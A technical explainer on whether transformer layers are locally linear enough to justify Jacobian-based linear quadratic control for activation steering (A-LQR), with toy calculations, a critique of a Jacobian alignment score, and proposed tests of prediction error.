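# Treating transformer layers as a locally linear system: when Jacobian-based control of activations is justified

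## Layers as time steps, and what the Jacobian of a layer is

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer takes in one vector of numbers per token and outputs another of the same length. These vectors are the model's activations. Activation steering changes them while the model runs, usually by adding a vector, without changing the model's weights. The aim is to change the text the model produces, for example to make it less toxic or more truthful.

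Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, studies how to push a changing system towards a desired state with little effort and despite disturbances. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) apply it to steering in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They treat the model's layers as time steps and approximate each layer by its matrix of first derivatives (its Jacobian). From these matrices they compute a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard feedback controller that goes back to Rudolf Kalman's work of 1960. They call their method Activation-LQR, or A-LQR. The regulator is optimal for linear systems, but a transformer isn't linear, so the case for A-LQR depends on how well a fixed matrix approximates a layer.

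The first control-theoretic accounts of language models, *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto et al., 2023) and *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava et al., 2023), treated each new token, rather than each layer, as a time step. They took the tokens so far as the state and the prompt as the control, and examined which outputs a suitable prompt can reach.

### From a forward pass to a controlled system

Take a text of P tokens. It enters the first layer as P vectors of d numbers each; in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, d is 4,096. A layer, or block, then works in two steps:

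$$z^{\text{attn}}_k = z_k + \text{Attn}_k(\text{Norm}(z_k)), \qquad z_{k+1} = z^{\text{attn}}_k + \text{MLP}_k(\text{Norm}(z^{\text{attn}}_k)).$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Attn is self-attention, the part of the layer that moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small neural network that acts on each position separately. In both steps, the layer adds the result to that step's input. This addition is called the residual connection, and it strongly affects the Jacobian.

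Skifstad and colleagues steer only at the last position, whose final activation determines the next token. The state z_k is then a single vector of d numbers, whereas a state made of all P vectors would grow with every new token. One can then write the whole layer as a function φ_k from d numbers to d numbers.

In these models a token cannot attend to later tokens, so a change at the last position leaves every earlier position unchanged at every layer. Holding the earlier tokens fixed is therefore exact within one forward pass. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) use the same restriction in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*. They call it the "frozen-context" map and write it as f(x; p), where p is the prompt. Including p is useful because the layer is a different function of the last activation for each preceding text. After each pass, the emitted token, and usually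 the steered activations that produced it, become part of the fixed context for the next pass. Skifstad and colleagues do not account for this when they compute the controller, and they reapply the controller in every pass.

With a steering vector u_k added after each layer, the system is

$$z_{k+1} = \phi_k(z_k) + u_k.$$

Most steering methods are open-loop, meaning they fix u_k in advance. A common method takes the mean activation over one set of prompts (harmless ones, for instance), subtracts the mean over a contrasting set (toxic ones), and adds some multiple of the difference. A feedback controller instead computes u_k from the activation z_k measured during the run.

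### What later layers do to a push

A vector u₅ added after layer 5 of a 32-layer model passes through 27 more layers before it affects the output, and each layer can turn, stretch or shrink it. If u₅ is very small, the resulting change after layer 32 is A₃₂A₃₁⋯A₆u₅, where A_k is the Jacobian of layer k.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed such products for Llama 3.1 8B on passages from Wikipedia. They summarised each product by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of its effect. The effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all the layers together, out of 4,096 possible directions. Most small changes to activations at the start of the network therefore have very little effect at the end, compared with the few that the later layers amplify.

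Nettasinghe and Joseph measured how this affects steering in GPT-2-large, an older and much smaller model. They added a small vector along a concept direction before one layer at a time and recorded how far a final concept score moved. The best layer depended on the task. On some tasks the effect rose almost steadily towards the last layers, while on others it had a broad plateau from the middle onwards. They then compared ways of distributing these pushes across layers to reach a given score, using the sum of squared push sizes as the measure. A schedule computed from a linear model of the layers had the smallest sum, or tied for it, in every case. Equal pushes at all layers often needed a sum two to five times as large, and a push at the last layer alone frequently needed one about ten times as large.

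That is fairly good evidence that knowing how a change to the activations propagates through later layers is useful. But it comes from one model family, and it doesn't show whether feedback helps, because the schedules were fixed in advance.

### The Jacobian of a block

The Jacobian A_k is a d×d matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j varies and the other inputs stay fixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's Jacobian has about 16.8 million entries. For a small displacement δ, φ_k(z + δ) is approximately φ_k(z) + A_kδ.

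Each of the layer's two steps adds something to its own input, so each has a Jacobian of the form "identity plus something", and the chain rule multiplies the two:

$$A_k = (I + M_k N'_k)(I + T_k N_k) = I + T_k N_k + M_k N'_k + M_k N'_k T_k N_k.$$

Here N_k and N′_k are the Jacobians of the two normalisations, T_k is that of attention and M_k that of the MLP. The identity I comes from the residual connection, which carries a push through the layer unchanged. T_kN_k gives the effect of the push through attention, and M_kN′_k gives its effect through the MLP. The last term gives its effect through attention and then the MLP.

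Normalisation contributes more than a rescaling. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models divide the activation by its root mean square s and multiply by learned scales g, and the derivative of that operation (leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) is

$$N = \frac{1}{s}\,\text{diag}(g)\left(I - \frac{zz^\top}{\|z\|^2}\right).$$

The larger the activation, the less a push of a given size changes the output of the branch after the normalisation. The bracketed term removes the part of the push along z, because lengthening a vector doesn't change its normalised form. To first order, that part passes through the attention sublayer only via the residual connection.

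For attention, consider one head, a unit that forms a weighted average of value vectors, one for each token. Its output at the last position is Σ p_jv_j. The weights p_j add up to one, and they depend on how well the last token's query vector matches the key vector of token j. (Bhargava and colleagues write out the same operation in matrix form for all positions at once.) A small push changes this output by

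$$p_P\,dv_P + \sum_j v_j\,dp_j.$$

The first part is the change in the last token's own value vector, scaled by the token's attention weight on itself. The second part is the shift in attention among the tokens, which occurs because the push changes the query and therefore the weights. This second part is close to zero when one token already has nearly all the weight. The keys and values of the earlier tokens don't change, but they appear in the formula as constants, so two texts that produced the same last activation would still have different Jacobians at that layer.

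A plain MLP computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is a smooth function applied to each hidden unit, and its Jacobian is W₂ diag(σ′(W₁x)) W₁. The weight matrices are fixed, but the slopes σ′(W₁x) depend on which hidden units the input activates. In the gated MLPs of newer models, the Jacobian has a second term of the same form.

Fernando and Guitchounts measured how far A_k is from the identity by subtracting I and dividing the norm of the remainder by the norm of the whole Jacobian. In Llama 3.1 8B, this ratio fell with depth from 0.963 to 0.518. The early layers are therefore far from the identity, and even where the residual connection contributes most, the remainder has about half the norm of the whole Jacobian. A controller that treated every layer as the identity would leave out a large part of the system.

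### A layer with two numbers

A toy layer with d = 2 and no attention shows how these quantities behave. Let

$$\phi(z_1, z_2) = \left(z_1 + 0.5\,z_2,\;\; z_2 + 0.5\,z_1^2\right), \qquad A(z) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ z_1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1s on the diagonal come from the residual connection. The lower left entry depends on the point at which we take the derivative, because the layer squares z₁.

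At the activation (1, 2), the layer's output is (2, 2.5) and the lower left entry of the Jacobian is 1. If the input is pushed by (0.1, 0), the Jacobian predicts that the output moves by (0.1, 0.1). It actually moves by (0.1, 0.105), and the difference, (0, 0.005), is called the remainder. With a push ten times larger, the predicted change is (1, 1) and the true change is (1, 1.5), so the remainder is a hundred times larger, at (0, 0.5). For a smooth layer, the remainder shrinks at least as fast as the square of the push, so a test with tiny pushes can give excellent results even if the Jacobian predicts the effect of large pushes poorly.

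The toy layer also shows why a controller has to look ahead. A push of (0.1, 0), which changes only the first number, becomes roughly (0.1, 0.1) after one layer. If the next layer has the same Jacobian, the push becomes (0.15, 0.2), which is two and a half times its original length and mostly along the second number.

### Linearising around an average

A layer's Jacobian is evaluated at a particular activation, so replacing a stack of layers with matrices requires choosing an activation at every layer. These activations, z̄₁, z̄₂, …, form the nominal trajectory, and the linear model describes deviations from it, δz_k = z_k − z̄_k.

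The obvious choice is to run a prompt and use the activations it produces. Nettasinghe and Joseph do this and compute a separate linear model for each prompt. Every nominal activation is then exactly what the layer below it puts out, and the only error of the linear model is the remainder:

$$r_k(\delta z_k) = \underbrace{\left[\phi_k(z_k) - \phi_k(\bar z_k)\right]}_{\text{true change}} - \underbrace{A_k\,(z_k - \bar z_k)}_{\text{predicted change}}.$$

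Skifstad and colleagues want one linear model for all prompts, so they take z̄_k to be the mean activation at layer k over prompts that show the desired behaviour. In their toxicity experiments, these are prompts with a toxicity score of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. There may be no prompt that produces this sequence of means, and the layers may not map one mean to the next. Suppose two prompts enter the toy layer with activations (0, 2) and (2, 2), whose mean is (1, 2). The layer sends them to (1, 2) and (3, 4), whose mean is (2, 3). But it sends the mean input (1, 2) to (2, 2.5), which falls short of the mean output by (0, 0.5).

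The theorem behind A-LQR contains a term for this gap, the residual ε_k, defined by z̄_{k+1} = φ_k(z̄_k) + ε_k. With it, the deviations obey an equation that involves no approximation at all:

$$\delta z_{k+1} = A_k\,\delta z_k + u_k + r_k(\delta z_k) - \varepsilon_k.$$

A-LQR computes its controller from the first two terms, which describe a linear time-varying system in which each step multiplies the state by a known matrix that may differ from step to step. It drops the remainder, which vanishes as the deviation shrinks, and the residual, which does not depend on the deviation. Even without steering, an activation exactly on the nominal trajectory leaves the layer displaced by −ε_k. To measure the residual, one can pass the mean activation through the layer and subtract the output from the next layer's mean activation, which takes one evaluation per layer. The residual should be larger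 when the prompts in the set are more varied, because the average then covers a wider and more curved stretch of the layer.

Attention makes the averaging harder to interpret. The attention term of the Jacobian depends on the keys and values of earlier tokens, but an averaged activation has no preceding tokens. Skifstad and colleagues write φ_k as a function of the last activation alone, so their equations don't specify which context to use. The choice affects both A_k and ε_k, so a replication should probably report it.

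The mean is also computed from harmless prompts, which need steering least. A toxic prompt's activations are already some distance from that mean before the controller acts, so the deviations in the equation are not guaranteed to be small.

### Four things that "linear" can mean

The weakest claim is that the layer has a derivative. Any smooth function has one, however strongly it curves away from the point where the derivative is taken. Skifstad and colleagues assume this when they require layers to be twice continuously differentiable. The assumption guarantees that A_k exists but doesn't establish how far from that point A_k is useful.

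A stronger claim is that the remainder stays small for displacements as large as those that occur during steering. For a controller, "local linearity" ought to mean this, and whether it holds always depends on the size of the displacement. In the toy layer, it holds for a push of 0.1 but not for a push of 1. Nettasinghe and Joseph describe their linear model as "deliberately local" and check every schedule it produces in the full network.

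"Locally linear" can also mean that a layer has nearly the same Jacobian at different activations. Skifstad and colleagues use the term this way to explain why they can avoid recomputing their controller. They say that the Jacobians at a fixed layer remain similar across the activations that inputs can reach. A layer can be nearly linear around each activation without having this property. In the toy example, the lower left entry of the Jacobian is 1 at (1, 2) and 3 at (3, 2). A push of (0.1, 0) leaves a remainder of only 0.005 at either point, so the layer is locally linear around both. But the Jacobian from (1, 2) predicts only about a third of the push's effect on the second number at (3, 2).

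There is a link between similar Jacobians and a small remainder, and it runs through the path between two activations:

$$r_k(\delta z) = \int_0^1 \left[A_k(\bar z_k + t\,\delta z) - A_k(\bar z_k)\right]\delta z\;dt.$$

The remainder is small if the Jacobian barely changes along the straight line from the nominal activation to the actual one. The whole matrix, or at least its action on δz, must stay similar all along that line. Similarity between the strongest directions of Jacobians sampled at separate points is weaker evidence, and comparisons between layers are weaker still. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024), by Murdock Aubry and colleagues, measures how well the Jacobians of different blocks align, excluding the residual connection. Two blocks' Jacobians can align on every input even if both change from one input to the next.

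A linear map can reproduce a model's output exactly for one input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), by James Golden, builds such a map by treating the nonlinear factors inside the network as constants while taking derivatives. For models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, the resulting "detached" Jacobian reproduced the output vector with a relative error of about one in a million, while the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce it. But this match holds for the unperturbed input, so it gives a controller little information about the effect of a push. In the toy layer, 0.5z₁² can be written as (0.5z₁)·z₁, with the bracket frozen at 0.5, its value for the input (1, 2). The matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) then yields the correct output, (2, 2.5). For the push of (0.1, 0), however, it predicts a change of 0.05 in the second number, when the true change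 is 0.105.

Jacobians of large models take a lot of time and memory to compute, so in A-LQR, Skifstad and colleagues compute them once, derive one set of gains (the matrices that turn a measured error into a steering vector), and use those gains for every prompt and every generated token. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) relies on the same kind of reuse for new video prompts. This reuse makes sense only if the Jacobian at the mean resembles the Jacobian at a new prompt's activations, and if steering moves the activations little enough that a Jacobian still predicts the effect well.

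The two requirements can fail separately, and each failure has a different remedy. If the Jacobians vary from prompt to prompt but the remainder stays small, one can still use the controller by computing new Jacobians for each prompt. If the remainder is large at the size of the interventions, computing new Jacobians at the unsteered activations won't help. One would have to steer less, or linearise again around activations close to the steered ones.

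## Testing whether one Jacobian can serve for many inputs

A-LQR can reuse one set of Jacobians only if a layer's Jacobian is roughly the same across inputs. Skifstad and colleagues compared Jacobians from different prompts and found that the Jacobians' strongest output directions overlap far more than expected by chance. This overlap doesn't show that one prompt's Jacobian can predict the effect of a push on another prompt, as a controller requires. The reported scores suggest that such predictions would often be rough.

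### The alignment experiment

The experiment uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$A = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots$$

Each piece takes the component of the input along a unit vector v_i, multiplies it by the singular value σ_i, and outputs the result along another unit vector u_i. The v's are the input directions (right singular vectors) and the u's are the output directions (left singular vectors). The pieces are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest.

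Skifstad and colleagues first looked at the singular values alone. They sampled Jacobians of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, at activations from related prompts, such as prompts about dogs. In each Jacobian, a few singular values were much larger than the rest, and the singular value curves for different prompts nearly coincided. However, they had normalised the values beforehand, so the curves would coincide even if one prompt's singular values were all twice as large as another's.

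They then compared directions by taking 50 Jacobians at each layer and scoring every pair (1,225 pairs) from 0 to 1. For prompts about different concepts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and were lower in between. For prompts about a single concept, "Cloud", the scores varied less across layers and were about 0.5 in the middle ones. As a baseline, they scored random orthogonal matrices the same way.

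They repeated the comparison on Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B and report the same pattern, but show the results only as shaded grids without numbers. More grids cover code prompts and legal-text prompts on four models up to Qwen2.5-32B. They also mixed code prompts with jailbreak-style adversarial prompts on Gemma-2-2B, and with Japanese prompts on three models. Jacobians from the same kind of prompt aligned better than Jacobians from different kinds, but some alignment remained across kinds.

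The mixed comparisons are probably the most relevant, since in the toxicity experiments A-LQR computes its Jacobians from harmless prompts and applies them to toxic ones. However, these comparisons pair Jacobians taken at the activations of individual prompts, whereas A-LQR takes the Jacobian at a mean activation and applies it to activations that steering has already moved.

### What a high score leaves open

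To score two Jacobians W and X, Skifstad and colleagues keep only the m strongest pieces of each. Call the results W_m and X_m. The score is then

$$\text{sim}_m(W,X) = \frac{\|W_m^\top X_m\|_*}{\|W_m\|_F\,\|X_m\|_F},$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries and ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. Their own formula has only the output directions and singular values in the numerator, (U_WΣ_W)ᵀU_XΣ_X, but it gives the same number. They require m to be much smaller than d, because almost any two matrices look alike once the subspaces fill most of the space. They don't give the value of m.

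The score is easier to interpret in another equivalent form:

$$\text{sim}_m(W,X) = \max_Q \frac{\langle W_m Q,\; X_m\rangle}{\|W_m\|_F\,\|X_m\|_F}.$$

Here Q ranges over all rotations and reflections of the input space, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the entrywise products of two matrices. The score is therefore the cosine between two matrices after the inputs of one are rotated or reflected to make the two as similar as possible. A running model applies no such transformation, so two layers with a perfect score can respond to the same input change in entirely different ways.

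A minimal example, which isn't from their paper, is the pair

$$W = u\,v_1^\top, \qquad X = u\,v_2^\top, \qquad v_1 \perp v_2.$$

Both matrices have one output direction, u, and one singular value, 1, so they score exactly 1. But Wv₁ = u, while Xv₁ = 0, so a controller that relied on W would predict that a push along v₁ produces u, when under X it would produce nothing.

Real layers also have a residual connection, which the example lacks, but adding one changes little. Suppose the two Jacobians are I + 10uv₁ᵀ and I + 10uv₂ᵀ, with u perpendicular to both v's. With m = 1, they score 0.99. The first maps a perturbation v₁ to v₁ + 10u, while the second leaves v₁ unchanged.

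The score also doesn't depend on sign or size. Comparing W with −W gives a score of 1 because a reflection of the inputs turns one into the other, and comparing W with 3W gives 1 because the formula divides by the norms. A controller with the wrong sign would push the activation away from its target.

The score can also be misleading in less contrived cases. In the toy layer from the previous section, the Jacobians at (1, 2) and (3, 2) score about 0.95 with m = 1, but using the Jacobian from (1, 2) to predict the effect of the push (0.1, 0) at (3, 2) gives an error equal to 64% of the true change.

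How much this matters in a real model depends on how much a layer's strongest input and output directions overlap. If they are nearly the same for each Jacobian, two Jacobians that share output directions probably share input directions too. Fernando and Guitchounts measured the overlap between the 64 strongest input directions and the 64 strongest output directions in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. An overlap of 1 means the two subspaces are identical, and about 0.016 is expected by chance. The overlap rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to about 0.70 at layer 29. They found a similar trend in OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B.

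So in early layers, which have some of the highest alignment scores, one can infer almost nothing about the input directions from the output directions. The output directions are more informative in late layers, although much of the overlap there comes from the residual connection. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity from the Jacobian, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every depth.

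### How large an error a score of 0.8 implies

The examples so far show that predictions can be bad even when the score is high. We can also ask how good the predictions could be at best, given the reported scores.

For a small push δ, the layer's response on prompt j is A_jδ, and the Jacobian from prompt i predicts A_iδ. Over random push directions, the root-mean-square error relative to the response is

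$$\frac{\|A_i - A_j\|_F}{\|A_j\|_F}.$$

The similarity score s gives a lower bound on this error. It is the cosine between the two matrices after the rotation that best aligns them, so their actual cosine can't exceed s. As with two arrows at an angle, the relative error is therefore at least √(1 − s²), whatever the relative sizes of the matrices. A score of 0.8 means an error of at least 60%, and a score of 0.5 means an error of at least 87%. For comparison, predicting that a push has no effect would give an error of 100%.

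This looks bad for the middle layers, where even prompts about the same concept scored only about 0.5. A-LQR steers at every layer, including these.

There are three reasons not to read too much into the bound. First, it applies to W_m and X_m, the strongest pieces, and the thousands of weaker directions may agree much better because the residual connection contributes the same identity matrix on every prompt. Second, it is an average over random directions, and the error could be smaller or larger for the particular directions used in steering. Third, feedback doesn't need an exact model. With an error of 60%, a predicted response can still lie within about 37 degrees of the true one, and a controller that keeps measuring the activation can correct some of the error. The experiment therefore supports a loose similarity between the Jacobians, which may or may not be enough for control, but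 it doesn't support treating them as interchangeable.

### Whether a few large directions could produce the alignment

The score weights each direction by its singular value, so one strong direction can dominate it. Suppose m = 20 and each of two Jacobians has one singular value of 10 and nineteen of 1. If they share the strongest output direction, and the other nineteen output directions of one are perpendicular to those of the other, the score is 100/119, or 0.84. That is as high as the best scores for Gemma-2-2B, even though the two Jacobians share only one output direction in twenty. Skifstad and colleagues found this kind of sharp peak in the singular values, but they don't give the ratio between the first and the rest.

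The baseline of random orthogonal matrices can't detect this, because all singular values of an orthogonal matrix are equal and no single piece can dominate. With m = 20 and Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 activation dimensions, two such matrices would score about 0.08. The real Jacobians are clearly more alike than that, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A better baseline would use matrices with the Jacobians' own singular values, one shared output direction and otherwise random directions. If these scored as high as the real Jacobians, the alignment would amount to one shared output direction.

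In many trained language models, a few activation coordinates take values far larger than all the others, and these may give the Jacobians for different inputs a common direction. The Jacobian of the MLP ends with the weight matrix W₂, which is the same for every input. If the rows of W₂ corresponding to these coordinates are much larger than the rest, most input perturbations that affect the MLP's output will mainly change these coordinates, whatever the prompt. The strongest output direction will then be nearly the same in every Jacobian, which could produce a high score.

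Large values alone don't have this effect. If a coordinate is large but hardly changes when one perturbs the activation, it adds little to the Jacobian. A large coordinate also affects the normalisation step, whose derivative removes the part of a perturbation that lies along the activation. If one coordinate dominates the activation on every prompt, the normalisation removes roughly the same input direction every time. That would be a real similarity between the Jacobians, but the score can't reflect it because it's on the input side.

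So large coordinates could account for the alignment, and someone with the 50 Jacobians could quickly find out whether they do. The squared entries of u₁ add up to one. If one or two coordinates make up most of that sum, one can delete the corresponding rows from every Jacobian and recompute the scores. Reporting the score for several values of m, with and without the weighting by singular values, would also help.

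If the scores collapsed after such a deletion, reusing the Jacobian might still be justified. The strong common response would still be real, and a controller should account for it. But the direction that represents toxicity, for example, may barely overlap with the deleted coordinates, and the scores would no longer be evidence that the rest of the Jacobian is similar across inputs.

### Other findings of linearity in transformers

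Several other studies report that transformer layers are linear, or nearly so, in some sense. Their claims differ from the claim that one Jacobian can be reused across inputs, though they are easy to confuse with it.

The study most similar to the alignment experiment is *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, from which Skifstad and colleagues adapted their score. It covers many open models from over eight organisations, mostly with more than a billion parameters. It finds that alignment between the Jacobians of different layers emerges during training, is stronger between neighbouring layers, and correlates with benchmark performance more closely than model size does. It also finds alignment across tokens, which is closer to the question of whether one Jacobian can be reused, because the activation differs from token to token. However, it shows only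 that dominant directions line up, which, as with the alignment score, is not enough for prediction unless the inputs and the strengths also match.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, uses "locally linear" to describe a map that is exact at one input. This map is the "detached" Jacobian from the previous section, computed by freezing the scale factor in each normalisation, the nonlinear factor in each gated activation and the attention weights. Golden demonstrates the method on models from six families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

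If anything, this work is evidence against reusing one Jacobian across inputs. The detached matrices differ for every input sequence, so one has to recompute them each time. In one example, Llama 3.2 3B generates "The 201" from only the marker that opens a text. The marker's embedding is the same at all three steps, but its matrix changes as the text grows. These matrices describe the whole network and omit the derivatives of the frozen parts, so one can't conclude that the ordinary Jacobian of a single layer varies as much.

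A third group of studies fits one linear map to the activations of many prompts. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) found a nearly perfect linear relationship between the activations of successive layers in models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM, with a score of 0.99 out of 1. The score fell when they removed the residual component. Each layer adds an output that is small compared with its input, so much of the fit reflects how little activations change between layers. They also removed some of the most linear blocks, or replaced them with linear approximations, with little effect on performance.

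Predicting activations accurately is easier than predicting how they respond to a push. Suppose activations have a length of about 100 and each prediction from a fitted map is off by 5, an error of 5%. If we use the map to predict how the output changes after a push of length 5, the errors with and without the push may cancel, or they may add up to 10, twice the length of the push. A low error on the activations therefore doesn't show that the map predicts the effect of a push accurately.

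In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) fitted one linear map of this kind for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They ran 100 questions per subject through Qwen2.5-3B and fitted each subject's map to all the steps from one layer to the next, across all its questions and all 36 layers. On average, the maps predicted the next activation with an error of 18% of that activation's length.

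They also tested a baseline that predicts the activation doesn't change. On the five subjects where they made this comparison, the baseline had an error of 24.5% and the fitted map had an error of 19.0%, so more than three quarters of the baseline's error remained after fitting.

The map explained about 99% of the squared length of the activations from layer 3 to layer 33, but only 73% at the last step, and at the first step it did slightly worse than predicting zero. Kayal and Dashti conclude that the first and last layers are strongly nonlinear. That doesn't quite follow, because one map had to serve all depths and most of the steps come from the interior. A first layer that was perfectly linear but had its own matrix would also fit badly. The pattern across depth is roughly the reverse of the one in the alignment experiment, where the early and late layers scored highest and the middle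 ones lowest. The two results are compatible because this study tests whether a common matrix carries activations from layer to layer, while the alignment experiment measures whether strong output directions recur across prompts.

Kayal and Dashti contrast their map with the Jacobian, which they describe as accurate near one activation but different for each input. They also split each subject's questions into two halves, fitted a map to each half and compared the maps' dominant directions. In 97% of cases, the closest match among 57 candidates was the map for the other half of the same subject. The best linear map therefore varies with the topic in a reproducible way, which is consistent with the Jacobian differing for each input.

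This could mean that layers act differently on different topics. It could also mean only that biology questions and law questions occupy different regions of activation space, which would make the fits differ even if every layer were perfectly linear. Kayal and Dashti note that they didn't compare their maps with simpler descriptions of a topic, such as its mean activation, and without that comparison we can't tell the two explanations apart.

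### Measuring the prediction error directly

The quantity that a controller needs is simple to write down. Take the Jacobian A_i from one input, apply a push δ to another input j, and compare the predicted change with the true one:

$$e_{ij}(\delta) = \frac{\|\phi^{(j)}(z_j + \delta) - \phi^{(j)}(z_j) - A_i\,\delta\|}{\|\phi^{(j)}(z_j + \delta) - \phi^{(j)}(z_j)\|}.$$

The superscript j means that the layer runs with the earlier tokens of prompt j. The vector inside the upper norm is the sum of (A_j − A_i)δ, which comes from using prompt i's Jacobian for prompt j, and the remainder r_j(δ), which comes from the layer's curvature. To separate them, one can repeat the measurement with prompt j's own Jacobian, which leaves only the remainder.

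*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) includes a measurement of that second kind. When 46 randomly selected Jacobians were each used to predict changes around the activation where they were taken, the error was about 5% for small pushes. This measurement doesn't cover using a Jacobian from one prompt to predict changes on another.

Skifstad and colleagues came close to making the cross-input measurement when they checked their tracking bound. They linearised around one trajectory, ran a random prompt with control applied, and computed the remainder at each layer. Dividing these remainders by the true change in output would give a closely related error, but they report only the bound they derived from the remainders.

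The data of Fernando and Guitchounts could also answer part of the question. They computed 1,000 Jacobians for each layer, one per text, and then averaged them. Among all single matrices, this average, Ā, has the smallest mean squared error for small random pushes across the sample, and its relative error is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{\|\bar A\|_F^2}{\text{mean of } \|A_i\|_F^2}}.$$

This requires only the norm of the average Jacobian and the norms of the individual Jacobians. An important limitation is that Fernando and Guitchounts passed each last-token activation through the layer without the preceding tokens. With a single token, the attention weights can't shift, so their Jacobians leave out the differences between prompts that come from the surrounding text. A high error in their data would be a serious problem for any method that reuses a single matrix, but a low error would be encouraging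 but incomplete evidence for such a method.

The formula also suggests changing A-LQR to use the mean of the Jacobians across the sample prompts instead of the Jacobian at the mean activation. The two matrices generally differ, and for small random pushes the mean Jacobian does at least as well on the prompts used to compute it. It takes more computation, because it needs a Jacobian for every prompt in the sample, but only once.

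Testing e_ij directly takes less computation than the alignment experiment. It requires one Jacobian, which the controller will also use, and two evaluations of the layer for each push on each new prompt. The new prompts should include the kinds of text the controller will be used on, such as toxic prompts when the Jacobian comes from harmless ones. The pushes should be realistic in size and include both random ones and those the controller applies.

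The test also needs a baseline, and the natural choice is the identity matrix, which predicts that the layer passes the push on unchanged. For small random pushes, the identity's error is the norm ratio from the previous section, which is close to 1 in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.5 in the late ones. A borrowed Jacobian with an error of 0.5 would therefore be very useful in an early layer but nearly useless in a late one, where the identity does about as well.

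If the error is low within one kind of prompt and high between kinds, as seems possible from the mixed alignment grids, one could compute a set of gains for each kind of text and select among them when a prompt arrives, rather than use one controller for everything or compute a new one for each prompt. Skifstad and colleagues put the gains for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at about 2 gigabytes, compared with 9.6 for the model itself, so keeping a few sets in memory would be feasible, though it would noticeably increase memory use.

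## Measuring the error at the size of the intervention

Even when someone takes the Jacobian at exactly the right activation, a large enough push makes it predict badly. The error is then the remainder r_k alone. Skifstad and colleagues assume in their theorem that close to the nominal activation the remainder obeys

$$\|r_k(\delta z)\| \le \tfrac{1}{2} L_k \|\delta z\|^2 .$$

L_k is the most the Jacobian can change per unit of distance moved. The bound then follows from the earlier integral for the remainder. In the toy layer, the remainder is (0, 0.5δ₁²), where δ₁ is the first coordinate of the push, so L is 1.

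The bound is easier to use as a relative error. If the Jacobian scales the push by a factor a, the remainder is at most L_k‖δz‖/(2a) times the size of the predicted change, so this relative bound doubles when the push doubles. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* measured its 5% error for small pushes. Steering pushes may well be large, since the same paper discusses why effective steering requires extreme amplification of features.

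### How to run the test

This test starts with the activation z at layer k for a prompt of the kind the controller will be used on, and a unit vector v, normally the steering direction at that layer. It adds t‖z‖v to z for values of t from about 0.01 to 1 or more. For each t, it runs the layer on the changed activation with the earlier tokens unchanged, and computes the relative error e(t) as in the test across inputs, but with the prompt's own Jacobian.

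The test doesn't require the full Jacobian, because automatic differentiation gives the product A_kv directly, using roughly as much compute as a few passes through the layer. On logarithmic axes, the plot of e against t is a line of slope 1 wherever the quadratic part of the remainder dominates. If e rises again at the smallest values of t, the likely cause is rounding. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), the response to ever smaller pushes stopped shrinking at about 0.0005, the spacing between neighbouring 16-bit numbers at the typical size of that model's activations. It's safer to run the test in 32-bit arithmetic.

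Random directions are a poor substitute for the steering direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most responsive directions they tested changed the model's output distribution up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive ones did.

It also helps to push both ways, by δ and by −δ. The linear parts of the two responses cancel, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\phi_k(z+\delta) + \phi_k(z-\delta)\right] - \phi_k(z)$$

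measures curvature without any Jacobian. A large value rules out local linearity at that size. A small value doesn't establish it, because cubic terms cancel here too.

The residual connection can make the linear approximation look more accurate than it is. It carries the push through the layer without error, which adds to the denominator of e(t) but not to the numerator. Suppose a push of length 1 makes the attention and MLP branches change the output by a further 0.2, and the remainder is 0.1. The relative error is then about 10%, but the remainder is half as large as the branches' contribution. As in the test across inputs, the identity matrix is the baseline to plot next to the Jacobian.

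For A-LQR, the length of the steering vector is not enough to set how far the test should push, because δz also includes the prompt's own distance from the mean activation. Two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 45% of that length apart. So the test should also start from the mean activation and use the actual displacements of steered prompts as the pushes. Otherwise the measured error can be small for gentle steering even though the controller operates much further from its reference point.

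### Normalisation as a worked example

The normalisation in a transformer block is simple enough to do by hand. Leave out the learned scales and take f(x) = x/‖x‖ in two dimensions, at x = (1, 0). Its Jacobian there has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). For the push (0, t), the Jacobian predicts the output (1, t), while the true output is (1, t)/√(1 + t²). The two vectors point the same way and differ only in length, so the norm of the error is

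$$\sqrt{1+t^2} - 1 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}t^2 .$$

| Push t | Predicted second coordinate | True second coordinate | Norm of the error | Error relative to the true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.005 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.287 | 0.044 | 15% |
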